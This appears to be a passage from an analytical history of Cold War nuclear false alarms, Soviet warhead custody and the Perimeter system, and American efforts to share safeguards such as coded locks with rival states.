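| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers therefore had to consider a possible threat about every five days in 1979 and about twice as often in early 1980. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on June 6, 1980. The Pentagon's account of that day mentions only a missile display conference, so the senators' count of four is probably right.

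One of these conferences began at four in the morning on October 3, 1979. A radar on the West Coast had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit, but indicated that a submarine had fired a missile that would land off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the call. He wrote later that day in a memorandum, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, that it was "very chilling" to hear officers express high confidence in the system and to wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes" (Odom, 1979).

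The duty officer in the Pentagon considered bringing in Brzezinski and the secretary of defense but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the missile and the expected time of impact was passing. Waiting for the expected impact is a very good way to expose a false alarm, but a country that plans to launch before impact cannot use it.

### The test data of November 1979

A test tape had caused the false warning about Tampa in 1962, and a similar error caused a larger false alarm on November 9, 1979. Simulated data about a mass Soviet attack entered the live system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command responsible for missile warning, and stayed there for three minutes. Screens showed 1,400 missiles on their way. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war took off without him.

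Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the incident to Carter in a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). He wrote that within a minute, officers noticed that the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had found nothing either, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles. Brown said that officers conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

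Other accounts differ on what NORAD concluded. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight minutes to decide that no attack was under way. A later publication by the National Security Archive says that after eight minutes NORAD reached the opposite conclusion. That would be much more alarming, but it is hard to reconcile with the fact that nobody held a missile attack conference. According to a White House list of procedures, which the Archive also published, a medium or high assessment from NORAD should have led to one immediately.

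It is also unclear how far the alert spread. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, while PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says Minuteman crews received preliminary launch warnings. Both could be true if the Pentagon did not count a preliminary warning as a change in alert. But Brown was also suggesting talking points to reassure Congress and the allies, so he had a reason to describe the alert narrowly.

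Officials told reporters that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but investigators could not reproduce the problem after months of work, and NORAD's commander left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. Brown assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Test data nevertheless passed as real twice more, on March 5 and 6, 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). Officers were monitoring both tests and caught the errors at once. NORAD then moved its testing to a separate building with its own computers, at a cost of $16 million.

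The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained privately to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The administration replied that parts of his message were "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, found the reply insulting and was disturbed by his colleagues' complacency about false alerts. Brezhnev's concern was reasonable, because Soviet officers might have seen American aircraft taking off and prepared their own forces in response.

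### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD continuously sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos.

The first error, on May 28, lasted six seconds. On June 3, at about 2:26 a.m., a screen at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, then 200. In less than two minutes, the command ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the Pentagon's screen later showed 220 missiles as having already landed. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The alert lasted about half an hour, and another on June 6 lasted 17 minutes.

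Officers soon suspected an error because the numbers made no sense, the displays at different command posts didn't match, and the satellites and radars had detected nothing. NORAD's own screens looked normal, and its staff could not see what they were sending to everyone else. Engineers later gave them a display of outgoing messages and changed the format of the tests.

In the best-known story about these alarms, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 2,200 missiles, and Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when he learned it was a mistake. Robert Gates, who worked with Brzezinski and heard the story from him, placed it in November 1979. Kimball places it on June 3, 1980, which fits better because the June alarm began at about the right hour and a chip that was producing twos could easily have produced the figure 2,200. But Kimball blames the simulated data, which caused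 the November alarm.

If the story is accurate, Brzezinski believed an attack was under way while duty officers already doubted it. He might have told the president the number of missiles without telling him about the officers' doubts.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" come close to starting a nuclear war, since officers had judged the data correctly and starting the bombers' engines was a sensible precaution. GAO wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. The senators are more convincing about the danger of war, because no sensor supported the warnings and nobody asked the president for a decision. But Brown told Carter that the alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious". He also worried that officers who had seen repeated false alarms might ignore a real one.

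Rivalry explains why so much depended on these computers, but not why they were so poor. GAO found no connection between the false alarms and the slow purchasing rules that the senators blamed for NORAD's outdated equipment. It attributed the alarms to faulty procedures and inadequate software checks, and delays in the wider computer programme to fragmented management. Eight contractors reported to four offices, and the military had insisted that NORAD use standard computers that did not suit its work. Fear of a surprise attack gave the United States a strong reason to fix these problems sooner. In 1985 GAO told Congress that NORAD had addressed some of the causes, but that false events had not stopped.

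### Petrov and Able Archer

On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched a few missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, did not report the warning as genuine. He later said he had reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. No missiles arrived. The usual explanation is that a satellite misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

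Petrov probably prevented a dangerous few minutes in Moscow, but saying he alone prevented a nuclear war overstates his role. His superiors and the political leaders would still have had to believe the warning and decide to retaliate, and Soviet radars could have contradicted the satellites. His reasoning also worked only because the false attack was small, so it would not have helped identify NORAD's simulated attack with 1,400 missiles as false.

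Relations were very bad that autumn. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner on September 1, and the United States was about to place new missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. In November NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union flew more reconnaissance missions and put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened readiness.

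Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. A 1984 American intelligence estimate called the Soviet reaction elaborate but concluded that the leaders did not think war was imminent. In 1990 a board of presidential advisers reviewed the evidence and took the fear much more seriously. The historian Simon Miles has since argued that the war scare is largely a myth and that Soviet intelligence understood it was watching an exercise.

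The aircraft movements do not settle the dispute, since a government might raise readiness out of fear, as a routine precaution or to send a message. No public evidence shows that Moscow was close to ordering a launch. Still, if Petrov's alarm had come during Able Archer, an officer in his position would have had more reason to believe it.

### The Norwegian rocket

On January 25, 1995, Russian radars detected a large scientific rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It looked like the start of an American attack, and President Boris Yeltsin later said that he had activated his portable nuclear command system. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alarm ended after several minutes, when it was clear from the rocket's path that it was not heading for Russia.

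This kind of error could still happen more than three years after the Cold War ended. But the end of the rivalry had probably made it less dangerous, because Yeltsin had little reason to expect an attack.

### Putting a number on the risk

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, tried to estimate how likely a false alarm is to start a war between the United States and Russia. Their model uses a fault tree, a diagram of the different combinations of events that could cause a disaster. It treats false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning they occur at random with a given average rate. The main inputs are that rate, the probability of a crisis between the two countries, and the probability that leaders would respond to a false alarm by launching missiles.

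A much simpler calculation shows how such a model works. If serious false alarms occur *r* times a year and each has a probability *p* of leading to a launch, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in *T* years is 1 − e^(−*rpT*). Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months make *r* about 2.7. Over 40 years, the chance would be about 10 percent if one serious alarm in a thousand led to a launch, and about 0.1 percent if one in a hundred thousand did.

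Nobody can measure *p*, because no alarm is known to have led to a launch and leaders cannot reliably say what they would do. The alarm rate is uncertain too. Barrett and colleagues note in their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) that there is little public data on how often the conferences took place. They also assume that the same basic systems and procedures had been in use since about 1975, although the United States had replaced computers and changed its procedures after the false alarms. Alarms are also not always independent, since one bad chip caused three within ten days.

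The model is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting a war. According to a summary by IEET, a technology ethics institute, the modeled risk fell when submarines stayed farther from the other country's coast or when both countries lowered their alert level part of the time. IEET adds that either step might change the risk of a deliberate war, which the model does not cover.

### Whether prompt launch is worth it

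The main argument for being able to launch quickly is that it discourages an attack on the silos, because an enemy that expects to hit empty silos has little to gain by striking first. Supporters add that having the option to launch on warning does not oblige a president to use it. They also fear that if both countries took their missiles off alert, each would rush to put them back on alert in a crisis and might mistake the other's doing so for an attack. An opinion article in Warrior Maven, a defence website, argues that critics have greatly exaggerated the near misses, and cites Hart and Goldwater's finding that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

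Critics reply that the United States does not need this option. Kimball argues that enough American and Russian weapons would survive even a massive attack to devastate the attacker. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), sees no appreciable security benefit in high alert. NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, stresses that nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Unlike starting a bomber's engines, firing a missile because of a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

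For the United States, the critics of launching on warning have the better case, because submarines at sea already made retaliation close to certain. The Soviet Union had a harder choice because so much of its force was in silos, but it could have kept more submarines at sea or relied more on mobile missiles. The threat to launch on warning also deters an enemy only if the enemy thinks the president might carry it out, and a president willing to do so is the most likely to act on a false alarm.

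With less rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union might have built fewer of the accurate, multiple-warhead missiles that made silos tempting targets. Even with the missiles they built, they could have planned to ride out an attack before retaliating.

### Launch policies today

The United States still keeps land-based missiles ready to fire within minutes. The Pentagon said in a 2022 review that the country could launch them during an attack but did not rely on doing so. *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) reports that a workshop of fifty experts expected launch under attack to become less important except in a sustained crisis. This would make calm years safer but leave the risk in a crisis, when leaders are most likely to believe a false alarm.

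Congress has twice required an outside review of the safeguards against accidental, unauthorized or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. The first ran from 1990 to 1992 and led the Navy to add coded control devices to its Trident missiles later that decade, according to *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025). The second finished shortly before President Trump returned to office in January 2025. As of October 2025, his administration had said nothing publicly about the review's findings or about acting on them. No other nuclear-armed country is known to have done such a comprehensive review.

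Russia's published doctrine, revised in 2024, allows a nuclear response once the government has reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies. The doctrine therefore permits, but does not require, a launch before the missiles land.

China has been moving toward launch on warning as well. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe an "early warning counterstrike" posture, in which satellites and radars would detect an attack and China would fire back before the first warhead exploded. China has also built large fields of new silos for missiles that it can launch quickly. It still promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but it could break that promise by accident if it acted on a false warning. When China kept its warheads off its missiles, people would almost certainly have discovered a false alarm before they could fire.

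## Soviet custody, safety practice and the Perimeter system

The Soviet Union also kept many of its warheads apart from its missiles and aircraft, and it is not known to have ever flown armed bombers on patrol. Because it was in the same rivalry as the United States, comparing the two helps show which American practices the rivalry required and which Washington chose.

### Who held the warheads

The first Soviet nuclear weapons were stored as separate components, which specialized crews had to assemble before use. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the nuclear industry stored, assembled and delivered the weapons for about ten years. Some accounts say instead that the security police held them during that time. The difference may be small, since Lavrentiy Beria, a former head of the security police, ran the bomb project until his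 arrest in 1953. Either way, the armed forces did not hold their own nuclear weapons, and political and military leaders apparently had to decide jointly to release them.

In 1958 the military took custody of the warheads through a new branch of the Defence Ministry, the 12th Main Directorate. The people who guarded the warheads were still separate from those who would fire them. If an order came, the directorate's staff would take the warheads out of storage, move them to an agreed place, and fit them to missiles or load them onto aircraft. The first Soviet long-range missiles were on duty without warheads.

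In the navy, by contrast, crews from the late 1950s took custody of nuclear torpedoes and missiles once these were aboard, which is why the captain of B-59 had a nuclear torpedo while he was out of contact with Moscow. The Soviet Union also stopped keeping warheads separate from land-based missiles in the second half of the 1960s, when it began to deploy missiles in silos that could stay ready to fire. The directorate installed each warhead and then handed the armed missile to its launch crew. Soviet commanders, much like the Americans before them, gave up physical separation where they wanted a weapon ready at short notice.

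As far as Podvig can tell, Soviet bombers took off with nuclear weapons only for nuclear tests, and he knows of only one that landed with a weapon aboard, after an aborted test. He explains that Soviet planners expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war, which would give them time to arm the aircraft. The US Strategic Air Command, by contrast, prepared for a surprise attack.

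### Blocking a launch from the centre

At first, Soviet units checked an order to use nuclear weapons by eye, comparing its authorization code with one that the General Staff, the central military command, had sent in advance. The weapons had no locks like the American permissive action links until much later, and participants in the workshop that Hayes and colleagues describe thought that American attempts to share that technology with Moscow had failed. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, said that both countries had essentially solved the problem of controlling short-range weapons by the late 1970s. His interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995).

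The Soviet government first examined its nuclear strategy seriously in the late 1960s, after rival missile designers had quarreled over the purpose of their missiles. A high-level commission recommended that the country plan to ride out an attack and then retaliate. This required a command network that would still work after nuclear explosions, and its designers also considered how to prevent a launch without orders. They decided that an unauthorized launch should be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. No test could have confirmed that the network met this standard, and tests could not confirm the American limits of 1968 either.

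The command network the Soviets built cannot physically carry a launch order in peacetime. The national leadership must first issue a "preliminary command", which connects the links between headquarters and the missiles. The general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff would probably all have joined the call by then. Podvig thinks the general secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone, whereas an American president can. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, before the leaders decided whether to give the launch order.

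Podvig argues that the Soviet Union therefore never made launch on warning its main plan. In the early 1980s it began preparing to fire during an attack, but only after the first explosions. He concludes that the most serious step Soviet or Russian leaders could have taken during the false alarms of 1983 and 1995 was to issue the preliminary command.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, instead describes launch on warning as the main Soviet option and says that a launch order required a "missile attack" signal from the warning system, not an explosion. The 2025 account is probably better, because it draws on interviews and documents that became available later. But Podvig accepts that the network could have carried a launch order based on a warning alone, so his reassurance about the false alarms depends on frightened leaders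 following the procedure.

Some evidence suggests that lower-ranking officers used their own judgment before obeying orders. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 missile-force command centres, and all but one recognized it as a mistake.

### Accidents and secrecy

The Soviet Union did not fly bombers on patrol with nuclear weapons, so it avoided accidents like those at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule. Its worst known accidents happened at sea, where it did keep nuclear weapons on patrol. According to Podvig, it lost three submarines and the 25 nuclear weapons they carried. The best-known losses are K-129, which sank in the North Pacific in 1968, and K-219, which sank in the Atlantic in 1986 after an explosion in a missile tube.

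Loading missiles in port was dangerous too. In September 1977, at Vilyuchinsk on the Kamchatka peninsula, a crew damaged the fuel tanks of an armed missile while loading it onto a submarine. The missile caught fire and exploded. Its warhead landed in the water and was recovered undamaged. On land, two armed missiles exploded in their silos in 1967. According to an official account, there were no other accidents of this kind, perhaps because crews fitted the warhead only after the missile was in its silo and fueled.

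Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases to compare with the 32 American accidents that Plummer and Greenwood counted, because Russia has published no full list and most of the evidence comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Reports of fires aboard submarines in port often omit whether nuclear weapons were aboard. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious accidents have come to light, while Maloney points out in *Dangerously Straining the System* (2015) that no study of Soviet incidents matches what is known about American ones. Both can be right, because a lost submarine is much harder to hide than a damaged warhead at a depot.

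The safety record for short-range weapons is especially hard to judge. Podvig found no known accidents involving them, although the military routinely moved large numbers by rail and brought thousands home as the Soviet Union fell apart. But one of his sources is a history of the 12th Main Directorate, which had little reason to disclose its failures, and he acknowledges that some incidents may have gone unreported.

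Soviet warning crews made some of the same mistakes as American crews. On January 13, 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The simulated Chinese attack set off an alarm that reached the General Staff. Officers cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were supposed to land. Simulated data also caused NORAD's large false alarm less than two years later.

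### How Perimeter works

If a country waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating, the first ones might kill the leaders who have to give the order. In the 1970s Soviet engineers began to design a backup system for this situation, called Perimeter. Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist in the missile forces, had the job of perfecting it. West Hawaii Today (2012) describes the system he took on as troubled and "partially automatic". Podvig relies heavily on a book about nuclear command that Yarynich published in 2003.

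The main accounts agree on the outline:

1. In a crisis, the leadership activates the system by authorizing a reserve command post to retaliate under certain conditions. According to Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the message includes part of the codes needed to unlock the missiles.
2. Equipment at the post checks whether it has lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as seismic shocks.
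3. Three or four duty officers in a concrete sphere deep underground near Moscow go through a checklist. If the system is on, the lines are dead and there is evidence of nuclear strikes, they have the authority to launch. This description comes from Daily Kos (2009) and appears to be that of David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a book about the system.
4. Special command rockets take off and broadcast the launch order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their own crews.

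The Soviet Union tested the Perimeter system on November 13, 1984. A mock war room in Leningrad sent the activating message to a radio station near Moscow. The station passed a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, and the rocket relayed it from space to a missile in Kazakhstan. That missile flew from its silo to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, but at first they looked like an unremarkable test.

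Blair called Perimeter a doomsday machine, while Podvig describes it as a communication system that people often mistake for one. They disagree less about the equipment than these labels suggest. Blair also wrote that a small team had to carry out certain procedures, and Podvig accepts that missiles could launch without their local crews. It remains uncertain how much the officers in the bunker were supposed to use their own judgment. If their orders were to launch whenever the three conditions held, they were there mostly to check that the sensors and telephone lines were working, although, unlike an electronic circuit, they could still have refused to launch.

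### The automatic version

Soviet designers planned a version of Perimeter that needed no decision from anyone in the bunker. Once activated, it would have launched the command rockets by itself unless it received an order to stop within a set time. According to the 2001 chapter, officials rejected this version because they feared nobody could stop it.

Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues in 1993 that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, with sensors for light, radiation and seismic shock. He said that his institute's director and the party official in charge of military industry both approved it, but that Akhromeev turned it down on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin and it "was never realized". A 1985 document supports his account. In it, Oleg Belyakov, head of the party's military industry department, complained that officials had neglected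 a proposal for a fully automated retaliation system. Podvig (2006), in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, points out that Belyakov also wanted to tell the adversary about the system.

The complaint is good evidence, because Belyakov had no reason to ask for a system that already existed. Surikov's story is odd in one respect, because Korobushin himself had told the interviewer months earlier that the "Dead Hand" existed. He may have used the name loosely for Perimeter as a whole. The fully automatic version very likely never entered service, at least in Soviet times. A Russian news report quoted in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* says that Russia has since modernized Perimeter, but does not say what has changed.

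### Whether Perimeter made a false alarm less dangerous

A leader who receives a warning of attack and has no backup must either fire at once or risk losing the ability to retaliate. With Perimeter, he could activate the system and wait. The officers in the bunker could retaliate even if an attack killed him, and if the warning was false, there would be no explosions and so no launch. This is a strong argument, and it makes Perimeter look safer than launching on warning.

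Although the Perimeter system allowed Soviet leaders to wait, no leader is known to have waited because he had it. Activating it during a crisis would also have left the final decision to a few junior officers. If a single nuclear weapon had then exploded by accident and the communication lines had failed, the checklist could have wrongly indicated an attack. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis.

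The secrecy around Perimeter is the hardest part to defend, because the system would have discouraged an American attack on the Soviet leadership only if the Americans knew about it, as Belyakov evidently understood. Soviet officials may have worried that publicity would help the Americans find and destroy the bunker and its antennas, but they could have announced that a backup existed without saying where it was. The announcement would probably have made such an attack less likely.

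The United States had the same problem and solved it by authorizing some military commanders in advance to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions at home. Blair writes that these arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. They also let a small number of officers start a nuclear war without a new order, and the government kept them secret too.

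### Political control or rivalry

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | A civilian agency at first, then the armed services | The nuclear industry at first, then a separate branch of the Defence Ministry; crews held the weapons on submarines and, later, in silos |
| Locks | Coded locks in Europe from the early 1960s, but none needing an outside code on submarine missiles | Locks on weapons came much later; the command network could not carry a launch order in peacetime |
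| Alert | Armed bombers in the air until 1968 and on runways until 1991; nearly all land-based missiles | No bombers; most land-based missiles from the late 1960s |
| Accidents | 32 between 1950 and 1980, including crashes of armed bombers | No official count; three nuclear-armed submarines lost and at least three armed missiles exploded in silos or in port |
| Openness | Many records released, often decades later | Mostly memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories |

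The Communist Party's wish to keep the armed forces under control is a good explanation for the separate custody of warheads, the need for several leaders to agree, and the decision to rely on one bunker near Moscow rather than give field commanders authority in advance. But Blair warned against taking this control for granted. In 1993 he wrote that the military in both countries held all the codes it needed to order an all-out attack.

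Political control explains the low readiness of the bombers less well. A party that distrusted its officers should have been most reluctant to arm submarines, which spent weeks far from Moscow, yet it armed them from the late 1950s. The Soviets were cautious partly because their first weapons needed assembly and their first missiles could not stay ready for long. They were also cautious because their planners did not need much of the force to survive, so keeping a dozen bombers in the air would have added little. According to one Soviet document, an attack would destroy roughly 85 percent of the mobile missile launchers, and the rest were to hit 80 American targets in return.

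Leaders' fear of nuclear war may also have mattered. According to the History News Network, a Soviet general recalled that Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when he had to push a button in an exercise, and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely only an exercise.

The Soviet military handled warheads carefully in peacetime, but its war plans were not necessarily cautious. Surikov said the basic plan was to strike first in a crisis, because knowledgeable leaders doubted that their forces could survive an attack. General Gelii Batenin, a former aide to Akhromeev, said the Soviet Union would have wanted to use nuclear weapons first if it saw NATO preparing to launch. Akhromeev and Podvig both deny that the Soviet Union could have carried out a disarming first strike on the United States for most of this period. Batenin's claim is compatible with these denials because he was talking about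 a war in Europe, but Surikov and Podvig cannot both be right about the main plan.

Rivalry mostly pushed the Soviet Union to favor readiness over safety. It was the reason the Soviet Union put warheads on missiles in silos and built Perimeter, a system that could retaliate after the country's leaders were dead. With less rivalry, the Soviet Union might have kept the warheads for its land-based missiles in storage, as China did for decades, and would have had much less need for Perimeter.

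## Sharing safety measures with the adversary

For most of the Cold War, American and Soviet engineers worked on similar safety problems and hid their solutions from each other. But each country had a selfish reason to want the other's weapons under firm control, because an accidental or unauthorized launch could kill millions of its own people. In the months after the Cuban missile crisis, a few American officials therefore tried to tell the Soviet Union how to prevent such a launch.

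### A speech for Soviet readers

On December 19, 1962, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, spoke at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He described several kinds of restraint that the United States was practising on its own. Some were meant to prevent a war started by an unauthorized or unintended firing. McNaughton distinguished administrative safeguards, which forbid an action ("you may not"), from physical ones, which prevent it ("you can not"). The two-person rule was an administrative safeguard, and the coded locks (PALs) that Kennedy had approved in June were physical ones.

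Negotiations on a nuclear test ban were stuck on whether foreign inspectors could visit test sites. Locks on weapons and two-person rules required no inspection, so Soviet commanders could adopt them in secret, without admitting that they had needed them.

The speech is the best documented part of what later accounts describe as a deliberate effort to reach Moscow in 1962 and 1963. These accounts also mention a meeting in Chicago and a Pugwash conference, one of a series of unofficial meetings between scientists from both blocs. Americans reportedly used a film about the two-person rule as well, but this is the least certain part of the effort.

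McNaughton was recommending something his own country had barely begun to do. Few if any of the new locks had reached American units by December 1962, and General Lemnitzer had objected to them in Congress only three months earlier. Soviet officers who studied American practice closely might have concluded that the Pentagon was less convinced of the locks' value than McNaughton was.

### What the Soviet Union did with the idea

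Soviet forces eventually adopted locks, but that is weak evidence that they got the idea from McNaughton. The Soviet locks came much later than the American ones, so if his advice was decisive, it took a long time to have an effect.

The Soviet leadership also had its own reasons to want physical locks on its warheads. *Warsaw Pact*, a history of Soviet nuclear control around the time of the Cuban crisis, reports that on October 25 Moscow sent General Pliyev a further cable forbidding him to use the warheads in Cuba without its permission. Leaders who had to keep sending such cables to an island thousands of miles away could see why a lock would be useful. The captain of B-59 was out of contact with Moscow, which was an even stronger reason to want one.

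The American effort may still have helped. A Soviet engineer who wanted to build a lock could point out that the Americans thought it worth the money, and a general could no longer claim that no serious military power would accept one. No known Soviet document shows anyone making this argument, so the effect could have been anywhere from useful to nonexistent. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) refers to American "cooperation" with the Soviet Union on locks, but that word is too strong for the 1960s, when nearly all the known information went one way.

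### Whether a safer adversary takes more risks

Some Americans objected at the time that the United States benefited from Soviet leaders' fear of their own weapons. If Soviet leaders trusted their controls and worried less about a rogue officer, they argued, those leaders might take more risks in a crisis, such as moving weapons out of storage or putting more of them on alert.

American behaviour gives this objection some support. The Air Force went back to flying the B28 bomb once designers had made it safer, and Kennedy resumed nuclear deliveries to allied forces once a lock programme was under way. If safety measures made the United States more willing to disperse its weapons, they could have had the same effect on the Soviet Union.

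How much this objection matters depends on how much of the danger the measure removes. Suppose, for illustration, that unauthorized use accounts for half the risk from each weapon on alert, and that a lock removes nine-tenths of that half. The risk from each weapon falls by 45 percent, so the Soviet Union would have to put about 82 percent more weapons on alert to bring the total danger back to where it was. But if unauthorized use accounts for only a tenth of the risk, an increase of about 10 percent would be enough, because a lock does nothing about false alarms and little about crashes. The objection is therefore strongest against a measure that removes a small danger and gives leaders a lot of confidence.

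Known Soviet decisions do not suggest that a lack of locks made Moscow cautious. In 1962 it sent unlocked tactical warheads to Cuba and nuclear torpedoes to sea. Later in the decade it put warheads on its missiles in silos so that it could fire them quickly, and it would probably have done so with or without better locks.

McNaughton gave another reason to want a more secure opponent. He argued in Ann Arbor that each side's fear of surprise attack increased the other's, and that the two could escape this cycle if at least one side had time. A government that worries less about losing its weapons, or losing control of them, is under less pressure to act on a doubtful warning. That reasoning would also have supported making Soviet missiles harder to destroy, which few in Washington wanted to do.

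The objection was worth considering, but it was not a good reason to keep quiet about locks. Withholding the idea would have left Americans exposed to a danger in the hope that it would frighten Soviet leaders into good behaviour, and the Cuban missile crisis had just shown that this hope was unreliable.

### Why some measures are easier to share

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) compares four attempts to share nuclear safety and security measures between the United States and another country: the Soviet Union in the 1960s, Russia and China in the 1990s, and Pakistan after 2001. Ding argues that the result depended largely on how complex the technology was. One country can pass on a simple idea by describing it, but sharing a complex device requires trust and close work between the two countries' engineers.

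The two-person rule is so simple that a country can write its own regulations after hearing of it, and describing it reveals nothing about warheads. The general idea of a coded lock is nearly as easy to explain.

Building a good lock into a particular warhead is much harder. Engineers have to know which circuits carry arming power, how someone with tools might get around the lock, and what happens to it in a fire. Much of this knowledge comes from experience and does not appear in drawings. An outside expert would need to know a good deal about the warhead, so the country that owned it would be showing a foreigner its weak points. The helper takes a risk too, since someone who understands American locks well might learn how to defeat them. The country receiving a foreign device also has to believe that it contains no hidden means of disabling the weapon.

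### Russia

American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992, soon after the Soviet Union broke up. The United States also supplied Russia with equipment, such as armoured blankets to protect warheads in transit and upgrades for the railway cars that carried them. None of this required either country to reveal how its warheads worked.

In December 1994, the two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, which gave the scientists a legal basis for more sensitive work. They studied how to store and monitor nuclear material, and how one country might verify the other's warhead dismantlement without learning the warheads' design. They agreed on security rules beforehand and mostly discussed methods and procedures rather than warheads. The exchange lasted until 2005.

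This is Ding's best evidence that trust between engineers matters. It is much weaker evidence about helping a rival, because the rivalry had largely ended. American officials in the 1990s worried less about Russia's strength than about its being too poor to pay its guards. Russia also had its own experienced designers and, by then, its own locks, so it did not depend on the Americans for anything as sensitive as a control device inside a warhead.

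### China

China asked the United States for help with locks in the 1990s but did not get the technology. Scientists from the two countries were already working together by then. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) that this work began after the political opening of the early 1970s. It soon covered nuclear research, power stations and the protection of civilian nuclear sites. China had started late in each of these fields and was "eager to learn".

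American and Chinese weapons scientists also began an exchange on arms control in 1994, the same year as the Russian agreement. Ding's contrast between Russia and China is therefore one of degree. The Chinese exchange was smaller, and it ended in 1999 after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. It is unclear whether the engineers trusted each other too little or might have built that trust if politicians had let them continue. In either case, few American officials would have wanted to defend sending warhead technology to China in 1999.

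The refusal probably did little harm at first. China kept its warheads apart from its missiles, which gave much of the protection that a lock provides. A lock would be more valuable now that China has large fields of silos for missiles it can launch quickly, but official contact has become harder.

Some unofficial work continued. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a programme that Stanford University ran with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020. Its subjects included protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism, which neither country wanted the other to face and both could discuss without mentioning their own warheads. In 2016 the American and Chinese governments opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security.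 Experts from both countries still met at the centre on July 28 and 29, 2026, in an unofficial dialogue that began in 2018.

### Pakistan

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials feared that extremists might get hold of a Pakistani nuclear weapon. David Sanger and William Broad of The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan protect its arsenal. The aid included helicopters, night-vision goggles and training. Some officials also wanted to share locks, but the administration decided that the law did not allow it. The Pakistanis suspected that an American device might contain a secret "kill switch".

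That suspicion fits Ding's argument well. But Pakistan was an American partner in the war in Afghanistan at the time, so the case shows how hard it is to share a lock even with a country that is not a rival. Pakistani officials have since said that their weapons have coded locks of Pakistani design. If so, the general idea reached Pakistan without the American device.

### How far four cases can go

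| Recipient | What was at stake | Result | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | The two-person rule and the idea of a lock | Moscow adopted locks, but years later | Soviet leaders' own fear of losing control |
| Russia, from 1994 | Joint technical work on warhead safety and security | An exchange that lasted about a decade | The end of the rivalry, and Russia's own expertise |
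| China, 1990s | Help with locks | No transfer | Accusations of espionage |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Help with locks | Equipment and training, but no locks | Legal limits and fear of sabotage |

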